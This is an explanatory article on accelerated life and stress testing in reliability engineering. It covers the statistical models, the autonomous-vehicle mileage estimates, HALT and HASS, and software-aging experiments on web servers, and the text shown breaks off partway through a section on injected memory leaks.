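# Accelerated Life and Stress Testing for Software and Machine-Learning Systems

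## What is accelerated testing, and why not simply test for longer?

Accelerated testing is a family of methods in reliability engineering. Engineers run a product faster, hotter or under a heavier load than in normal use, so that failures that would otherwise take years appear within days or weeks. Manufacturers have tested electronics, vehicles and household appliances this way for decades, and software engineers and machine-learning researchers have since adopted the methods and much of the vocabulary.

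People run accelerated tests either to find and fix weaknesses or to predict how long a product will last and how often it will fail once customers have it. A chamber full of hot circuit boards looks about the same in both cases, but prediction requires far stronger evidence. Much confusion comes from estimating a product's lifetime from a test run only to find weak parts.

### Faults, failures and the bathtub curve

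Reliability is the probability that a system does what it should for a stated period under stated conditions. *Reliability Growth* (2015), the National Research Council's study of American defence systems, stresses that reliability always depends on the environment and on how the system is used. A laptop that almost never fails in its first year in an office may do badly over five years in a desert. Engineers call the loads, inputs and surroundings of ordinary operation the use conditions.

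They also distinguish between faults, errors, and failures, which are often used interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is a defect in the system itself, such as a hairline crack in a solder joint or a missing check in a program. An error is the wrong internal state that results when something triggers the fault. For example, the cracked joint might lose contact for an instant, leaving the wrong number in a memory cell. A failure occurs when the system visibly stops doing its job. Many faults exist for years without producing an error, and many errors disappear before anyone notices. A fault that has not yet caused a visible failure is called a latent fault, and accelerated testing is largely a search for these.

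The timing of failures also matters. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far. If f(t) is the density of failure times and R(t) is the probability of surviving past time t, the hazard rate is h(t) = f(t)/R(t). Because of the division by R(t), the hazard rate can be high even when f(t) is low. For example, few washing machines fail in their thirtieth year because few last that long, but a machine that does has a high hazard rate.

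The textbook curve of hazard rate against age for a large batch of hardware is shaped like a bathtub. The rate starts high because some units leave the factory with defects such as bad joints or contaminated parts. As those units fail, the rate falls, even though no single unit has improved. The rate then stays flat for a long period, when failures come from accidents such as power surges and age makes little difference. Finally, it climbs as parts wear out. The curve is an idealisation, and many products show only part of it, but it has practical consequences. The National Research Council points out, for example, that preventive maintenance makes no sense for units with a constant failure rate, since old units are no less reliable than new ones. Software doesn't physically wear out, but software aging, the build-up of errors such as leaked memory in a running program, can produce a similar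 late rise.

### Why ordinary testing runs out of time

Testing for longer, instead of adding stress, can take more time than a schedule allows. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose schedule leaves eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. Under use conditions, a well-made component will probably not fail in those eight months.

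Testing more units can replace testing for longer only if the hazard rate is constant. Twelve machine-years of washing can mean one machine running for twelve years or 624 machines running for a week. If bearings wear out after thousands of loads, running 624 machines for eight loads each provides no information about that failure.

Even when the chance of failure never changes, showing that it is small takes many trials. If each trial fails independently with the same small probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p compatible with a failure-free record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

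After n trials without a failure, a tester can put an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. After a hundred such trials, the rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or roughly 4.7 million if one fails.

Doctors know this bound as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons who might mistake a run of operations without complications for proof of safety. Drug regulators apply it to side effects that nobody observed in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the resulting frequencies can be higher than the true ones. Because the rule gives an upper bound, a trial with 300 patients and no cases of a side effect yields a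 bound of 1 in 100, even if the drug never causes it.

The best-known application to a machine-learning system is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock. It used as its benchmark the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. The required distance falls to about 64 million miles at 50% confidence, a level that carmakers sometimes accept for components, and rises to more than 420 million at 99%.

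The figure of 275 million miles also assumes that the cars cause no deaths. If their death rate is the same as that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, from (1.96/0.2)², and therefore about 8.8 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need some 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock conclude that the safer the cars get, the harder it becomes to measure their safety.

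Waymo has now driven nearly that distance, with over 270 million fully autonomous miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, by its own count. But it drove them largely in a service already open to passengers, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could demonstrate before release. The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same risk. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, quotes the researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the RAND result but says it holds only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Developers revise their software constantly. Waymo's cars also keep to pre-mapped urban roads, as Quartz (2026) reported, whereas the benchmark of 1.09 covers every kind of road in the country.

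Waymo makes a better comparison, with human drivers in the same cities. It reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about three crashes instead of an expected 58. This is strong evidence about serious crashes as a group, but much weaker evidence about deaths alone.

A contributor to the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread objected that a fleet of a hundred cars was too small. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. The calculation is correct and useful to a manufacturer that already has 100,000 cars on the road, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to put them there.

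### Ways to make failures come sooner

Escobar and Meeker list four methods of acceleration. The simplest is to raise the use rate, and their example is a bearing in a washing machine agitator. Its median life is 12 years at 8 loads a week, or about 5,000 loads. At 16 loads a day, or 112 a week, the machine reaches 5,000 loads in about 45 weeks, so the median life drops to roughly 10 months. The acceleration factor is lifetime under use conditions divided by lifetime under stress, which here is 112/8 = 14. The tester can get useful information within weeks, without waiting for every bearing to fail.

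All of this assumes that a bearing survives the same number of loads however quickly they are run. Statisticians call this reciprocity, and the assumption can be wrong in either direction. A toaster needs to cool between slices, so if testers run it without a pause, heat builds up and it may fail after fewer cycles than it would in a kitchen. Certain components in copying machines last for more cycles when the machine prints faster. Some products also deteriorate while idle, and a test that removes the idle time misses that damage.

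Use-rate acceleration works by filling in idle hours, so it offers much less for a product that already runs continuously. Running each cycle faster can help, within limits. In metal fatigue testing, where testers repeatedly bend or pull a specimen until it cracks, a million cycles take about five hours at 50 cycles per second. A hundred million take around 20 days, and going faster risks heating the metal and changing the result.

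A second method is to use more intense radiation. Ultraviolet light degrades paints, plastics and epoxies, and gamma rays degrade the electrical insulation in nuclear plants, so a stronger source delivers years of exposure in less time. This is similar to the washing machine example, with radiation dose in place of the number of loads.

Engineers can also speed up aging itself. Higher temperature or humidity accelerates the chemistry behind some failures, such as an adhesive bond weakening or a conducting filament growing across an insulator until it causes a short circuit.

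The remaining method is to raise the level of a load such as voltage, pressure or the size of temperature swings. A unit fails when its strength drops below the load on it. Strength usually declines with age, so a unit under a heavier load fails sooner. Escobar and Meeker reserve the word "stress" for these loads, but many engineers use it for any condition, including heat and humidity, that a tester deliberately makes harsher than it would be in normal use.

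Real tests often combine these methods, which makes the results harder to interpret. For example, raising the voltage can both speed up an electrochemical reaction and strain the weakened material. Escobar and Meeker warn that in such cases researchers may not understand the physics well enough to say what the result implies for normal use.

### Tests that predict and tests that find weak points

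An accelerated life test (ALT) is a quantitative test that estimates lifetime or failure rate under use conditions. The engineer already knows which kind of failure matters and has some reason to believe that a particular formula, called the stress–life relationship, links the level of stress to the time until failure. She tests groups of units of a fixed design at several stress levels, records when each unit fails, and usually stops before all of them have failed. She then uses the formula to estimate how long units would last under use conditions. According to the National Research Council, this works best when one failure mode dominates and depends on a single type of stress, which is why engineers mostly apply it to components and seldom to whole systems.

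A highly accelerated life test (HALT) is a qualitative test used to break a prototype, learn why it broke, and improve the design. A HALT does not measure lifetime, although its name suggests a faster ALT. A highly accelerated stress screen (HASS) comes later, in production, when the design is settled. The manufacturer briefly stresses every unit, or a sample of them, to catch defective ones before they ship. A HASS targets the early failures at the left end of the bathtub curve.

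Laboratories differ in how they run a HALT, but *What Is A Typical HALT Procedure?*, from the commercial test laboratory DES, is a fair guide. Engineers mount a working prototype in a chamber that can heat, chill and shake it, and they check its functions throughout. They first cool the chamber from 10 °C in steps of 10 degrees until the product stops working properly. They then apply rapid temperature ramps, followed by vibration in rising steps, and then temperature and vibration together. Finally, they push the temperature until the product is permanently damaged.

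The engineers are looking for two kinds of limit, the operating limit and the destruct limit. Suppose a circuit board works at −30 °C, resets itself at −40 °C, and recovers when the chamber warms up again. Its lower operating limit is −30 °C. If a component cracks at −70 °C and the board stays dead at room temperature, the engineers have found its lower destruct limit. The *Glossary of Reliability Terms* from ESPEC, a maker of test chambers, likewise defines the operating limit by failures that go away when the stress drops and the destruct limit by failures that don't.

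After finding a limit, the engineers trace the failure to its root cause, perhaps a connector that shrinks in the cold, and fit a better one. If they cannot repair the weak part on the spot, they may shield it from the heat or vibration and keep testing the rest of the board. Then they raise the stress again until something else fails. Each round should leave the design with more margin, so a HALT contributes to reliability growth, the fall in failure rate as engineers find and repair faults.

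The limits are useful again when production starts. A HASS has to be harsh enough to break a bad solder joint within minutes but stay well inside the destruct limit, because the units that pass go to customers. Manufacturers therefore often put a few sound units through the screen many times to check that a single pass uses up very little of their life.

### Why a HALT gives no lifetime, and who minds

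Engineers can't use HALT to predict how long a board will last, even if it survived −60 °C and violent shaking. The stress kept rising, so no unit spent long at any one level, and no formula converts minutes at −60 °C into years on a desk. The engineers also changed the design after each failure, so the early results apply to a design that no longer exists. HALT may also miss whole classes of failure. The National Research Council explains that it usually relies on temperature and vibration alone because the effects of humidity take a long time to appear, so a board could pass with wide margins and still corrode in its fourth year.

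Another problem is that some of the failures that do appear would never happen in service. Escobar and Meeker insist that engineers study the root cause of every failure and judge whether it could occur in use before they change anything. They cite the statistician Wayne Nelson, who called qualitative tests of this sort "elephant tests" and described a company that spent heavily to remove a failure mode that only the high stress had produced.

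Collins, Huzurbazar and Warr (2024) report in *Highly accelerated life testing (HALT)* that HALT remains controversial after at least four decades of use and that statisticians do not understand it well. The paper attributes much of the conflict between engineers and statisticians to their different aims. Engineers want to find and eliminate failure modes, and will gladly use very harsh conditions if they work. Statisticians want a defensible estimate of a quantity such as mean time between failures, and they see a procedure that tests few units under changing conditions while the design also changes.

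The statisticians are clearly right about prediction, and the better accounts of HALT concede this. Their objection has less force against HALT as a way of finding faults. An engineer who can replace a weak connector for a few cents has little reason to ask how often it would have failed. Nelson's example matters when the fix is expensive. Collins and colleagues suggest using a quick HALT to identify the failure modes that deserve a proper quantitative test, with knowledge of the physics helping to connect the two. That is sensible when the suspect part is cheap enough to test many copies of it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide whether to pay for a redesign without knowing how often the failure would have occurred.

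## How do failures under high stress become a prediction for normal use?

An accelerated life test measures failure times under high stress, such as heat or high voltage. To predict how long the product will last in normal use, an engineer needs a probability distribution that describes how failure times vary among units at one stress level. She then uses the stress–life relationship to extrapolate that distribution to normal conditions.

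### The Weibull distribution

Engineers most often use the Weibull distribution, in which the proportion of units that have failed by time t is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β].

The scale η is the time by which about 63% of units have failed, whatever the value of β, so it is a rough measure of how long units last. The shape β determines how the hazard rate, h(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1), changes with age. The hazard rate falls if β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1, and rises if β is above 1. A single Weibull distribution can therefore describe any one phase of the bathtub curve, but not the whole curve.

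Two products with the same scale η can have very different shares of units fail early, depending on the shape β. If η is ten years and the warranty lasts one year, about 9.5% of units fail under warranty when β is 1, but only 0.1% when β is 3.

### How stress rescales time

In the standard model, which statisticians call scale-accelerated, stress divides every lifetime by the same number:

T(stress) = T(use)/AF,

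where AF is the acceleration factor. With a factor of 20, a unit that would have failed after 20 months fails after one month, and a unit that would have lasted 20 years lasts one year. On a logarithmic time axis the whole distribution slides to the left and keeps its shape. For a Weibull distribution, η shrinks by the acceleration factor and β stays the same.

Proportional hazards, a different model common in medical statistics, assumes that stress multiplies the hazard rate by the same number Ψ at every age, so h_stress(t) = Ψ × h_use(t). The scale-accelerated model instead assumes that a stressed unit ages AF times as fast, which gives h_stress(t) = AF × h_use(AF × t). For a Weibull distribution, this equals AF^β × h_use(t), so both models hold, with Ψ = AF^β. Escobar and Meeker note that the Weibull is the only distribution for which the two models coincide. With any other distribution,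 a stress that multiplies the hazard speeds up early and late failures by different amounts, so no single acceleration factor exists.

Even with a Weibull distribution, the acceleration factor and the hazard ratio are easy to confuse. If the shape parameter β is 3, a stress that shortens life tenfold multiplies the hazard rate by 1,000. An engineer who mistook that 1,000 for the acceleration factor would predict a life 100 times too long.

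### Temperature and the Arrhenius law

Molecules need a minimum energy before they react, and more of them have it at higher temperatures. Svante Arrhenius found in the late 1800s that the rate of a simple chemical reaction is proportional to exp(−E/kθ). Here E is this minimum energy, called the activation energy, in electronvolts (eV), k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin), and θ is the absolute temperature in kelvin. Arrhenius arrived at the formula from observation, and Henry Eyring later provided a physical theory for a slightly more general version.

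If a part fails once a reaction has consumed a certain amount of material, a reaction that runs 20 times as fast will reach that point 20 times sooner. The acceleration factor is then the ratio of the two reaction rates:

AF = exp[(E/k)(1/θ_use − 1/θ_test)].

This physical argument is good for a single reaction, but real degradation usually involves several steps, each with its own activation energy. The formula then works only if one slow step controls the overall rate. Escobar and Meeker call this a strong assumption that engineers can seldom verify completely, and they prefer to call E a "quasi-activation energy" in most accelerated tests.

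Suppose a chip will run at 55 °C (328.15 K) and engineers test it at 125 °C (398.15 K). The difference between 1/328.15 and 1/398.15, divided by Boltzmann's constant k, is 6.22 per electronvolt. If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, the exponent is 4.35 and the acceleration factor is about 78, so 1,000 hours in the oven represent nearly nine years of use. If it is 0.5 eV, the factor is only about 22, and the same 1,000 hours represent two and a half years. The same test results would therefore support a five-year service requirement at 0.7 eV but not at 0.5 eV, and the engineer may have looked up the activation energy rather than measured it.

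A cooler test depends less on that constant but also achieves less, as the same formula shows for 85 °C:

| Activation energy | Factor at 125 °C | 1,000 hours stand for | Factor at 85 °C | 1,000 hours stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years | 4.4 | 6 months |
| 0.6 eV | 42 | 4.8 years | 5.9 | 8 months |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years | 8.0 | 11 months |

Engineers can estimate the activation energy by testing at several temperatures. The logarithm of lifetime plotted against 1/θ should be a straight line with slope E/k. Escobar and Meeker show such a plot for an electronic device meant to operate at 10 °C. By the end of the test, 14 of 15 units had failed at 80 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C, 10 of 100 at 40 °C, and none of 30 at 10 °C. The slope comes from the three hotter groups, and the 10 °C group is a weak check that the line does not greatly overestimate lifetime.

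Engineers often don't run that many tests and instead estimate the constant from experience with similar products. For one adhesive-bonded power element, that estimate was only a range of 0.4 to 0.6 eV, so the acceleration factor between 50 °C and 120 °C could be anything from 13 to 46. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (Thomas, 2015), a Sandia National Laboratories report, repeats Wayne Nelson's remark that many acceleration factors are company tradition whose origins people may have forgotten.

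### Voltage and the inverse power law

For voltage, pressure and mechanical load, engineers usually turn to the inverse power law:

AF = (V_test/V_use)^n.

Escobar and Meeker illustrate this extrapolation with generator insulation intended for 120 volts per millimetre. Testers ran 15 specimens at each of five levels between 170 and 220 volts per millimetre for 6,480 hours, and 39 of the 75 survived. The fitted exponent was about 9, so the predicted life at 120 volts per millimetre is (170/120)⁹, or about 23, times the life at 170. An exponent of 7 would give a factor of 11, and an exponent of 11 would give 46. No specimens failed at 170, so the estimate depends on failures at 190 and above, even further from the intended voltage.

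The physical case for the inverse power law is weaker than for the Arrhenius law. Insulation loses strength with age and breaks down when its strength falls below the voltage across it. If the strength declines as δ × t^(−1/n), it reaches the voltage V at time (δ/V)^n, and the ratio of lifetimes at two voltages follows the inverse power law. The starting strength δ varies from specimen to specimen but cancels out of the ratio. This derivation makes the formula plausible, but it assumes the shape of the decline and uses no knowledge of what happens to the molecules. Engineers trust the law mainly because it has described many earlier tests well.

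A related law, the Coffin–Manson relationship, covers parts that crack from repeated heating and cooling. The number of cycles to failure falls as a power of the temperature swing, with an exponent of about 2 for some metals and about 5 for the plastic around integrated circuits.

### What the prediction takes for granted

With these formulas, an engineer can turn failures under stress into a lifetime under use conditions if five assumptions hold:

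1. The same mechanism causes failures at the test stress and under use conditions.
2. The stress–life relationship is known and monotone. More stress always means a shorter life, and the formula holds all the way from the test levels down to use conditions.
3. The distribution of failure times keeps its shape as the stress changes.
4. The test units are representative of the units that customers will receive, and they fail independently of one another.
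5. The design stays fixed, so the units in the test and the units in service are the same product.

A HALT, with its repairs along the way, breaks at least the last of these.

The stress–life relationship is hard to check from the test itself, because few or no failures happen near use conditions. In one test of springs, Escobar and Meeker compared different formulas relating a spring's life to how far it is compressed. The usual logarithmic form predicted that a tenth of the springs would fail by 900 million cycles, while a linear form predicted 84 million. The logarithmic form fit the data better, but the data could not rule out the linear one. It is sensible to recalculate the prediction under each plausible formula, as they did. If the product is acceptable under all of them, uncertainty about the formula does not affect the decision to accept it.

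The shape of the lifetime distribution can also change with stress. In fatigue tests, lifetimes typically vary more at low stress than at high stress, and an analyst who ignores this may overestimate how long the weakest parts will last in use. In *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data*, Konar, Jat and colleagues (2026) let both the shape and the scale depend on temperature and voltage. They therefore have to estimate two extra coefficients from the same failures, and early and late failures no longer share an acceleration factor.

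Thomas gives an example in which the required test time depends heavily on the assumed shape of the failure-time distribution. Sandia engineers wanted to show, with 50% confidence, that at least 95.5% of a certain component would survive 14 hours of temperature cycling. Testing 15 units for 14 hours without a failure would have been enough. The proposal was to test two units for longer, assuming that failure times follow a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter β of at least 2. Each unit must then survive 14 × (15/2)^(1/β) hours, which is 38.3 hours if β is 2 but 105 hours if β is 1. Even 30 complete failure times determine β only to within about 15%, and a test of two units without a failure provides no information about it.

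The plan also relies heavily on the two units being representative. If one component in fifty has a bad joint, a sample of two will include a bad one only 4% of the time. Thomas reports that uneven production, not weak design, has caused most of the unreliability in the nuclear weapon components Sandia looks after. Testing two good units for longer or under harsher conditions would never reveal defects in the other units.

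### Several ways to fail

Meeker and Escobar (1998) warned in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* that predictions beyond the range of the data raise serious concerns. These predictions are riskiest when a product can fail in more than one way, because stress may speed up each failure mode by a different factor.

A chip might fail because a bond corrodes or a seal leaks. Suppose that at 125 °C the bond has a median life of 1,000 hours and an activation energy of 0.7 eV, while the seal has a median life of 2,000 hours and an activation energy of 0.5 eV. Most chips tested at that temperature would fail because of the bond. At 55 °C, the bond's median life is 78,000 hours, but the seal's is only 45,000. Customers would mostly see leaking seals after about five years, whereas an engineer who studied the bonds would have predicted nine. The failure modes that high stress accelerates most tend to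 cause most failures in the test, and those that matter in ordinary use tend to be rare in it, so the test makes the product look more reliable than it is.

A similar problem arose with parachute nylon. Researchers aged samples at nine temperatures between 37 °C and 138 °C for up to five and a half years and measured how much strength they lost. Thomas reproduces the Arrhenius plot, which bends. The line through the hotter samples corresponds to an activation energy of about 1.0 eV, and the line through the cooler ones to about 0.25 eV. This bend is expected when two reactions occur at once and the one with the lower activation energy dominates at lower temperatures. The researchers concluded that the hot data alone would have overpredicted life by many orders of magnitude. The two fitted lines imply a hundredfold error at 37 °C and a larger one at cooler temperatures.

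Temperature cycling creates the same difficulty in a single package. With the Coffin–Manson exponents above, doubling the temperature swing speeds up cracking fourfold in the metal and 32-fold in the plastic.

The usual remedy is to model each failure mode separately and then combine them. Shi, Truong-Ba and colleagues do this for LED lighting in *Gamma Process Degradation Modeling and Performance-Driven Opportunistic Maintenance Optimization* (2026). In an LED light, the emitter fades gradually and the electronics that power it fail suddenly, but the industry's standard test covers only the fading. Shi and colleagues model the fading with an Arrhenius law, assuming that its mechanism is the same at every temperature, and the electronics with a separate Weibull distribution. The combined model correctly counts a light as failed when its electronics die, even if the emitter is still bright.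 The method depends on identifying every important failure mode beforehand.

### Stress that creates failures and stress that hides them

Very high stress can also cause failures that would not occur in normal use. In one test of electromagnet insulation intended for 50 kilovolts per millimetre, lifetimes at four levels from 100 to 219 closely followed the inverse power law, but those at 361 did not. Insulation engineers suspected heat build-up that was unimportant at lower voltages, and Escobar and Meeker left those failures out of the analysis. They describe the same problem in a test of LEDs at 130 °C and 40 milliamperes. When engineers first included those results, the estimated lifetimes in normal use were physically impossible. The error might have gone unnoticed if the estimates had looked reasonable.

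The needless redesign Nelson described involved a transformer for television sets. According to Thomas, hundreds of thousands were already in service when an engineer found the new failure mode in a highly accelerated test, and no transformer of the old design ever failed that way in use. An analyst using those test failures in a lifetime formula would have wrongly forecast a large number of returns. The company also had much better evidence from the transformers in service, since a common defect would have appeared fairly soon among so many units.

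A test can err in the opposite direction when more stress prevents a failure. Thomas mentions stress voiding, in which tiny voids inside an integrated circuit slowly grow until they break a connection. Raising the stress sometimes stops the voids from forming. Porter's *Wrong Method* describes valves that failed at one temperature but worked well above and below it. A test at a few fixed temperatures would almost certainly have missed the fault. Porter recommends varying all the stresses at random and in combination, which is a good way to find faults but makes it very hard to estimate a lifetime from the data. The stress–life formulas in this section cannot represent either case because they all assume that harsher conditions bring failure sooner.

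Engineers can use simulation to find how far they can raise the stress before the failures change. Valentin, Cunningham and colleagues (2002), in *Virtual Life Assessment of Electronic Hardware*, modelled two circuit boards for a US Marine Corps amphibious vehicle, with expected lives of 6.5 and 7.5 years. When they raised the vibration in the model, the failures moved to different places on the boards, so they left the vibration unchanged and accelerated only the temperature cycles. This gave an acceleration factor of nearly 100. By changing how the test fixture held the boards, they raised the factor above 300 while keeping the main failure sites the same. At that rate, the test would take about a week.

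Those are predictions from a model, and the paper reports no physical test to confirm them. They also far exceed the factors of about 10 that the reliability engineer Ralph Evans accepted. Escobar and Meeker quote him as saying that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". His limit is too strict as a general rule, since a well-understood reaction can justify more, but the table for 55 °C shows why he was suspicious. An error of 0.2 eV changes the answer by less than half at a factor of around 8, and by more than two thirds at a factor of 78.

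### Choosing stress levels and sample sizes

Before an accelerated life test, engineers decide how many stress levels to use and how many units to test at each. Many divide the units equally, which Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list as a common mistake. In *A General Simulation-Based Optimisation Framework for Multipoint Constant-Stress Accelerated Life Tests*, McGrath and Burke (2025) search for better plans by computer. For each candidate plan, they simulate 1,000 tests on units whose true lifetimes they know, fit a model to each test, and measure how far the predicted median life under normal use is from the true median. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the plan to reduce the error.

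When the logarithm of life falls in a straight line as stress rises, the best test plan uses two stress levels. With 100 units and stress on a scale from 0 to 1, it puts 82 units at 0.2 and 18 at 0.9, the highest level allowed. The lower level is about the lowest at which nearly all the units still fail before the test ends. Most of the units go there because it is closest to use conditions, so errors there affect the prediction most. The inverse power law leads to a similar split. A quadratic relationship needs three levels, with about 72 units at the lowest, 22 in the middle and 6 at the highest. An older rule of thumb, which divides the units in the ratio 4:2:1, gives significantly worse predictions in this example. Moving about five units from one level to another makes no measurable difference.

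These plans are the best only if the assumed relationship is correct. A straight line always fits the results from two stress levels, so an engineer can't discover that the true relationship bends, as it did for the nylon. Adding a third level reduces precision somewhat but is usually worth it. The plans also depend on rough values for the quantities the test is meant to measure. McGrath and Burke get these values from a preliminary test, which in their simulated examples uses 180 units, more than the 100 in the test they are planning.

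They also apply the method to a manufacturer's electronic components, which are meant to run at 2.1 kilovolts. The manufacturer had tested 23 components at each of seven voltages from 2.5 to 5 kilovolts for up to six months, and none failed at the two lowest. With the same 161 components, the improved plan tests about 80 at 2.9 kilovolts, 60 at 4 and 21 at 5. Under the fitted model, the typical error is then about a tenth of the predicted median life. That figure includes only sampling error, not error in the model. McGrath and Burke chose the model, a quadratic, because it fitted best, but Escobar and Meeker warn that quadratics in particular can fit the data very well and still give nonsense outside the range of the data.

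Engineers can rely less on an untested formula if they measure deterioration instead of waiting for failures. Thomas describes a test of lithium-ion cells that counted a cell as worn out once its internal resistance had risen by 30%. Cells at 55 °C reached that point in just over six months. A model based on cells at 40, 47.5 and 55 °C predicted an average life of 12.6 years at 30 °C, the temperature of normal use. The researchers also kept cells at 30 °C, so they could compare the prediction with those cells' slowly rising resistance years before any of them would wear out. This method works only if engineers can measure something that changes reliably as failure approaches.

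Data from products already in the field provide another check. Meeker, Escobar and Hong (2009), in *Using Accelerated Life Tests Results to Predict Product Field Reliability*, fit a model that links life-test results to field data such as warranty returns, and use it to predict how a new product will fail in the same environment. A manufacturer can do this only after selling a similar product to customers who use it in much the same way.

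## How was accelerated testing adapted to software?

Accelerated testing works only if stress makes a system fail sooner, as heat does when it weakens a solder joint. Matias and Trivedi (2011), in *Accelerated life tests and software aging*, accept this condition and argue that many programs meet it, because a running program can deteriorate even though its code stays the same no matter how often it runs.

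### How a running program ages

A running program's internal state includes the memory it has reserved and the locks that stop two parts of it from changing the same data at once. Small errors can build up in this state. For example, a program can reserve memory and never give it back (a memory leak), fail to release locks, leave finished tasks running, or break up free storage into pieces too small to use. This buildup is called software aging. Garg, van Moorsel and colleagues (1998) note in *A Methodology for Detection and Estimation of Software Aging* that it eventually makes the program crash or hang.

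Kishor Trivedi of Duke University has worked on the subject since the 1990s. His 2021 conference slides, *Accelerated Life Testing (ALT) Applied to Software Systems*, list a six-hour failure at Amazon Web Services and a one-hour failure of Google Docs, both caused by memory leaks.

An aging-related bug is a fault that makes errors accumulate, so that the program slows down or becomes more likely to fail. The failure comes long after the fault is first triggered. If a program leaks memory, for example, the first lost kilobyte does no harm, and the crash may come weeks later, after many thousands more have been lost, so a one-hour test before release would miss the bug.

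The usual remedy is to restart the program before it fails, which researchers call software rejuvenation. A restart clears the accumulated errors but leaves the bug in place. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan describe a form of this built into the Apache web server, which kills and recreates its processes after they have served a certain number of requests. To choose a sensible restart interval, an operator needs to know how long the program usually lasts. Observing this can take months, which is the practical reason for wanting to predict the program's lifetime.

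### The Apache experiment

Matias, Trivedi and Maciel (2010), in *Using accelerated life tests to estimate time to software aging failure*, tried the full quantitative method on Apache. Version 2.0.48 leaks memory when it serves dynamic pages, which the server builds for each request. Matias and Filho (2006) had found in an earlier experiment on a web server that page type and size accounted for over 99% of the variation in the memory used by server processes, so page size was a natural choice of stress.

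The team tested one server process at a time and counted it as failed when it grew past 100 megabytes. They reasoned that a machine with 3 gigabytes of memory might run 200 such processes, and that 30 of them would fill the memory if each reached 100 megabytes. They measured time in batches of 100 requests and checked the process's size after each batch.

The experiment comprised 21 tests, seven at each of three page sizes, and a Weibull distribution fitted the failure times best at all three. Trivedi gives the fitted values but not the page sizes. Working back from the fitted curve suggests sizes of about 400, 600 and 800 kilobytes.

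| Stress level | Page size implied by the fit | Weibull scale, in batches | Weibull shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 390 kB | 93.3 | 24.1 |
| Middle | 600 kB | 38.3 | 25.0 |
| High | 780 kB | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The team then fitted an inverse power law to all the failures together. Its exponent was 2.03, so doubling the page size cuts the process's life to about a quarter. They predicted a mean life of 365 batches for normal use, with pages of 200 kilobytes. When they ran the server at that size, they observed a mean of 344 batches, or 34,357 requests.

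The published prediction of 365 batches doesn't quite follow from the published parameters. The mean life at page size s is Γ(1 + 1/β)/(v × s^w), where Γ is the gamma function, v is 5.787 × 10⁻⁸, w is 2.034 and the common shape β is 18.94. At 200 kilobytes this gives 351 batches, too large a difference to be a rounding error. The team may have used a slightly smaller page, since 196 kilobytes would give 365. The published prediction was 6% above the observed mean and the recalculated one is 2% above it, both good results. The observed mean also fell inside the prediction's 90% confidence interval.

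The 21 accelerated tests took 105,600 requests in total. At the normal page size, 21 tests of average length would have taken 721,497, nearly seven times as many.

It worked well partly because the extrapolation was short. The smallest stressed page was about twice the normal size, and the team had good evidence that the same leak caused the failures at every level. The failure times also varied little, because each failure was the sum of many small leaks. A Weibull shape of 24 implies a standard deviation of about 5% of the mean, so seven such tests estimate the mean with a standard error of about 2%. If the hazard rate were constant, the standard error would be 38%.

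Software also avoids the uneven production that Thomas found in weapon components, because every test runs an identical copy of the program and the "units" are repeated runs. But the workload still has to be representative, and real websites serve pages of many sizes. If half the pages are 100 kilobytes and half are 300, the average is still 200. But assuming the leaks add up, the exponent of 2.03 means that memory leaks about 26% faster than it would if every page were 200 kilobytes.

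Counting requests instead of hours also assumes that each request leaks the same amount however quickly requests arrive. The conversion between the two is valid only under that assumption, since 34,357 requests take about nine and a half hours at one request per second but less than one hour at ten per second. Engineers make the same reciprocity assumption about washing machines.

### Measuring the leak instead of waiting for the failure

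A tester can save much more time by measuring how fast memory use grows under stress and calculating when it would reach the limit. Matias, Barbetta and colleagues (2010), in *Accelerated degradation tests applied to software aging experiments*, did this with a web server. They first ran designed experiments to find the workload features that speed up aging, which they called "aging factors". They then measured deterioration at several stress levels, fitted a formula linking the two, and used it to estimate the distribution of lifetimes in normal use. This reduced the experimental time by a factor of about 685.

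The much larger saving depends on the extra assumption that the leak won't slow down, speed up, or come in sudden jumps later in the process's life, which the tester never sees. If it does, the estimate will be wrong. The earlier test of lithium-ion cells had the same weakness, although memory is easier to measure than a battery's condition.

### A longer extrapolation: the online bookstore

The Apache team could check their prediction against real failures in normal use. In *Injecting Memory Leaks to Accelerate Software Failures* (2011), Zhao, Jin and colleagues tried to predict a time to failure that was too long to check that way. They set up an online bookstore with 100 simulated customers, following a standard benchmark called TPC-W, and limited the server to 128 megabytes of memory.

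They then added a memory leak, a form of error injection. After a random number of visits to the search page, the altered program set aside about one megabyte of memory and never released it. They ran seven tests at each of four leak frequencies, and the server ran out of memory after 7 to 23 minutes. The stress was the rate of memory loss, which ranged from 56 to 166 kilobytes per second. Without the added leaks, the server lost about 0.012 kilobytes per second, so even the mildest stress was some 4,500 times the normal level.

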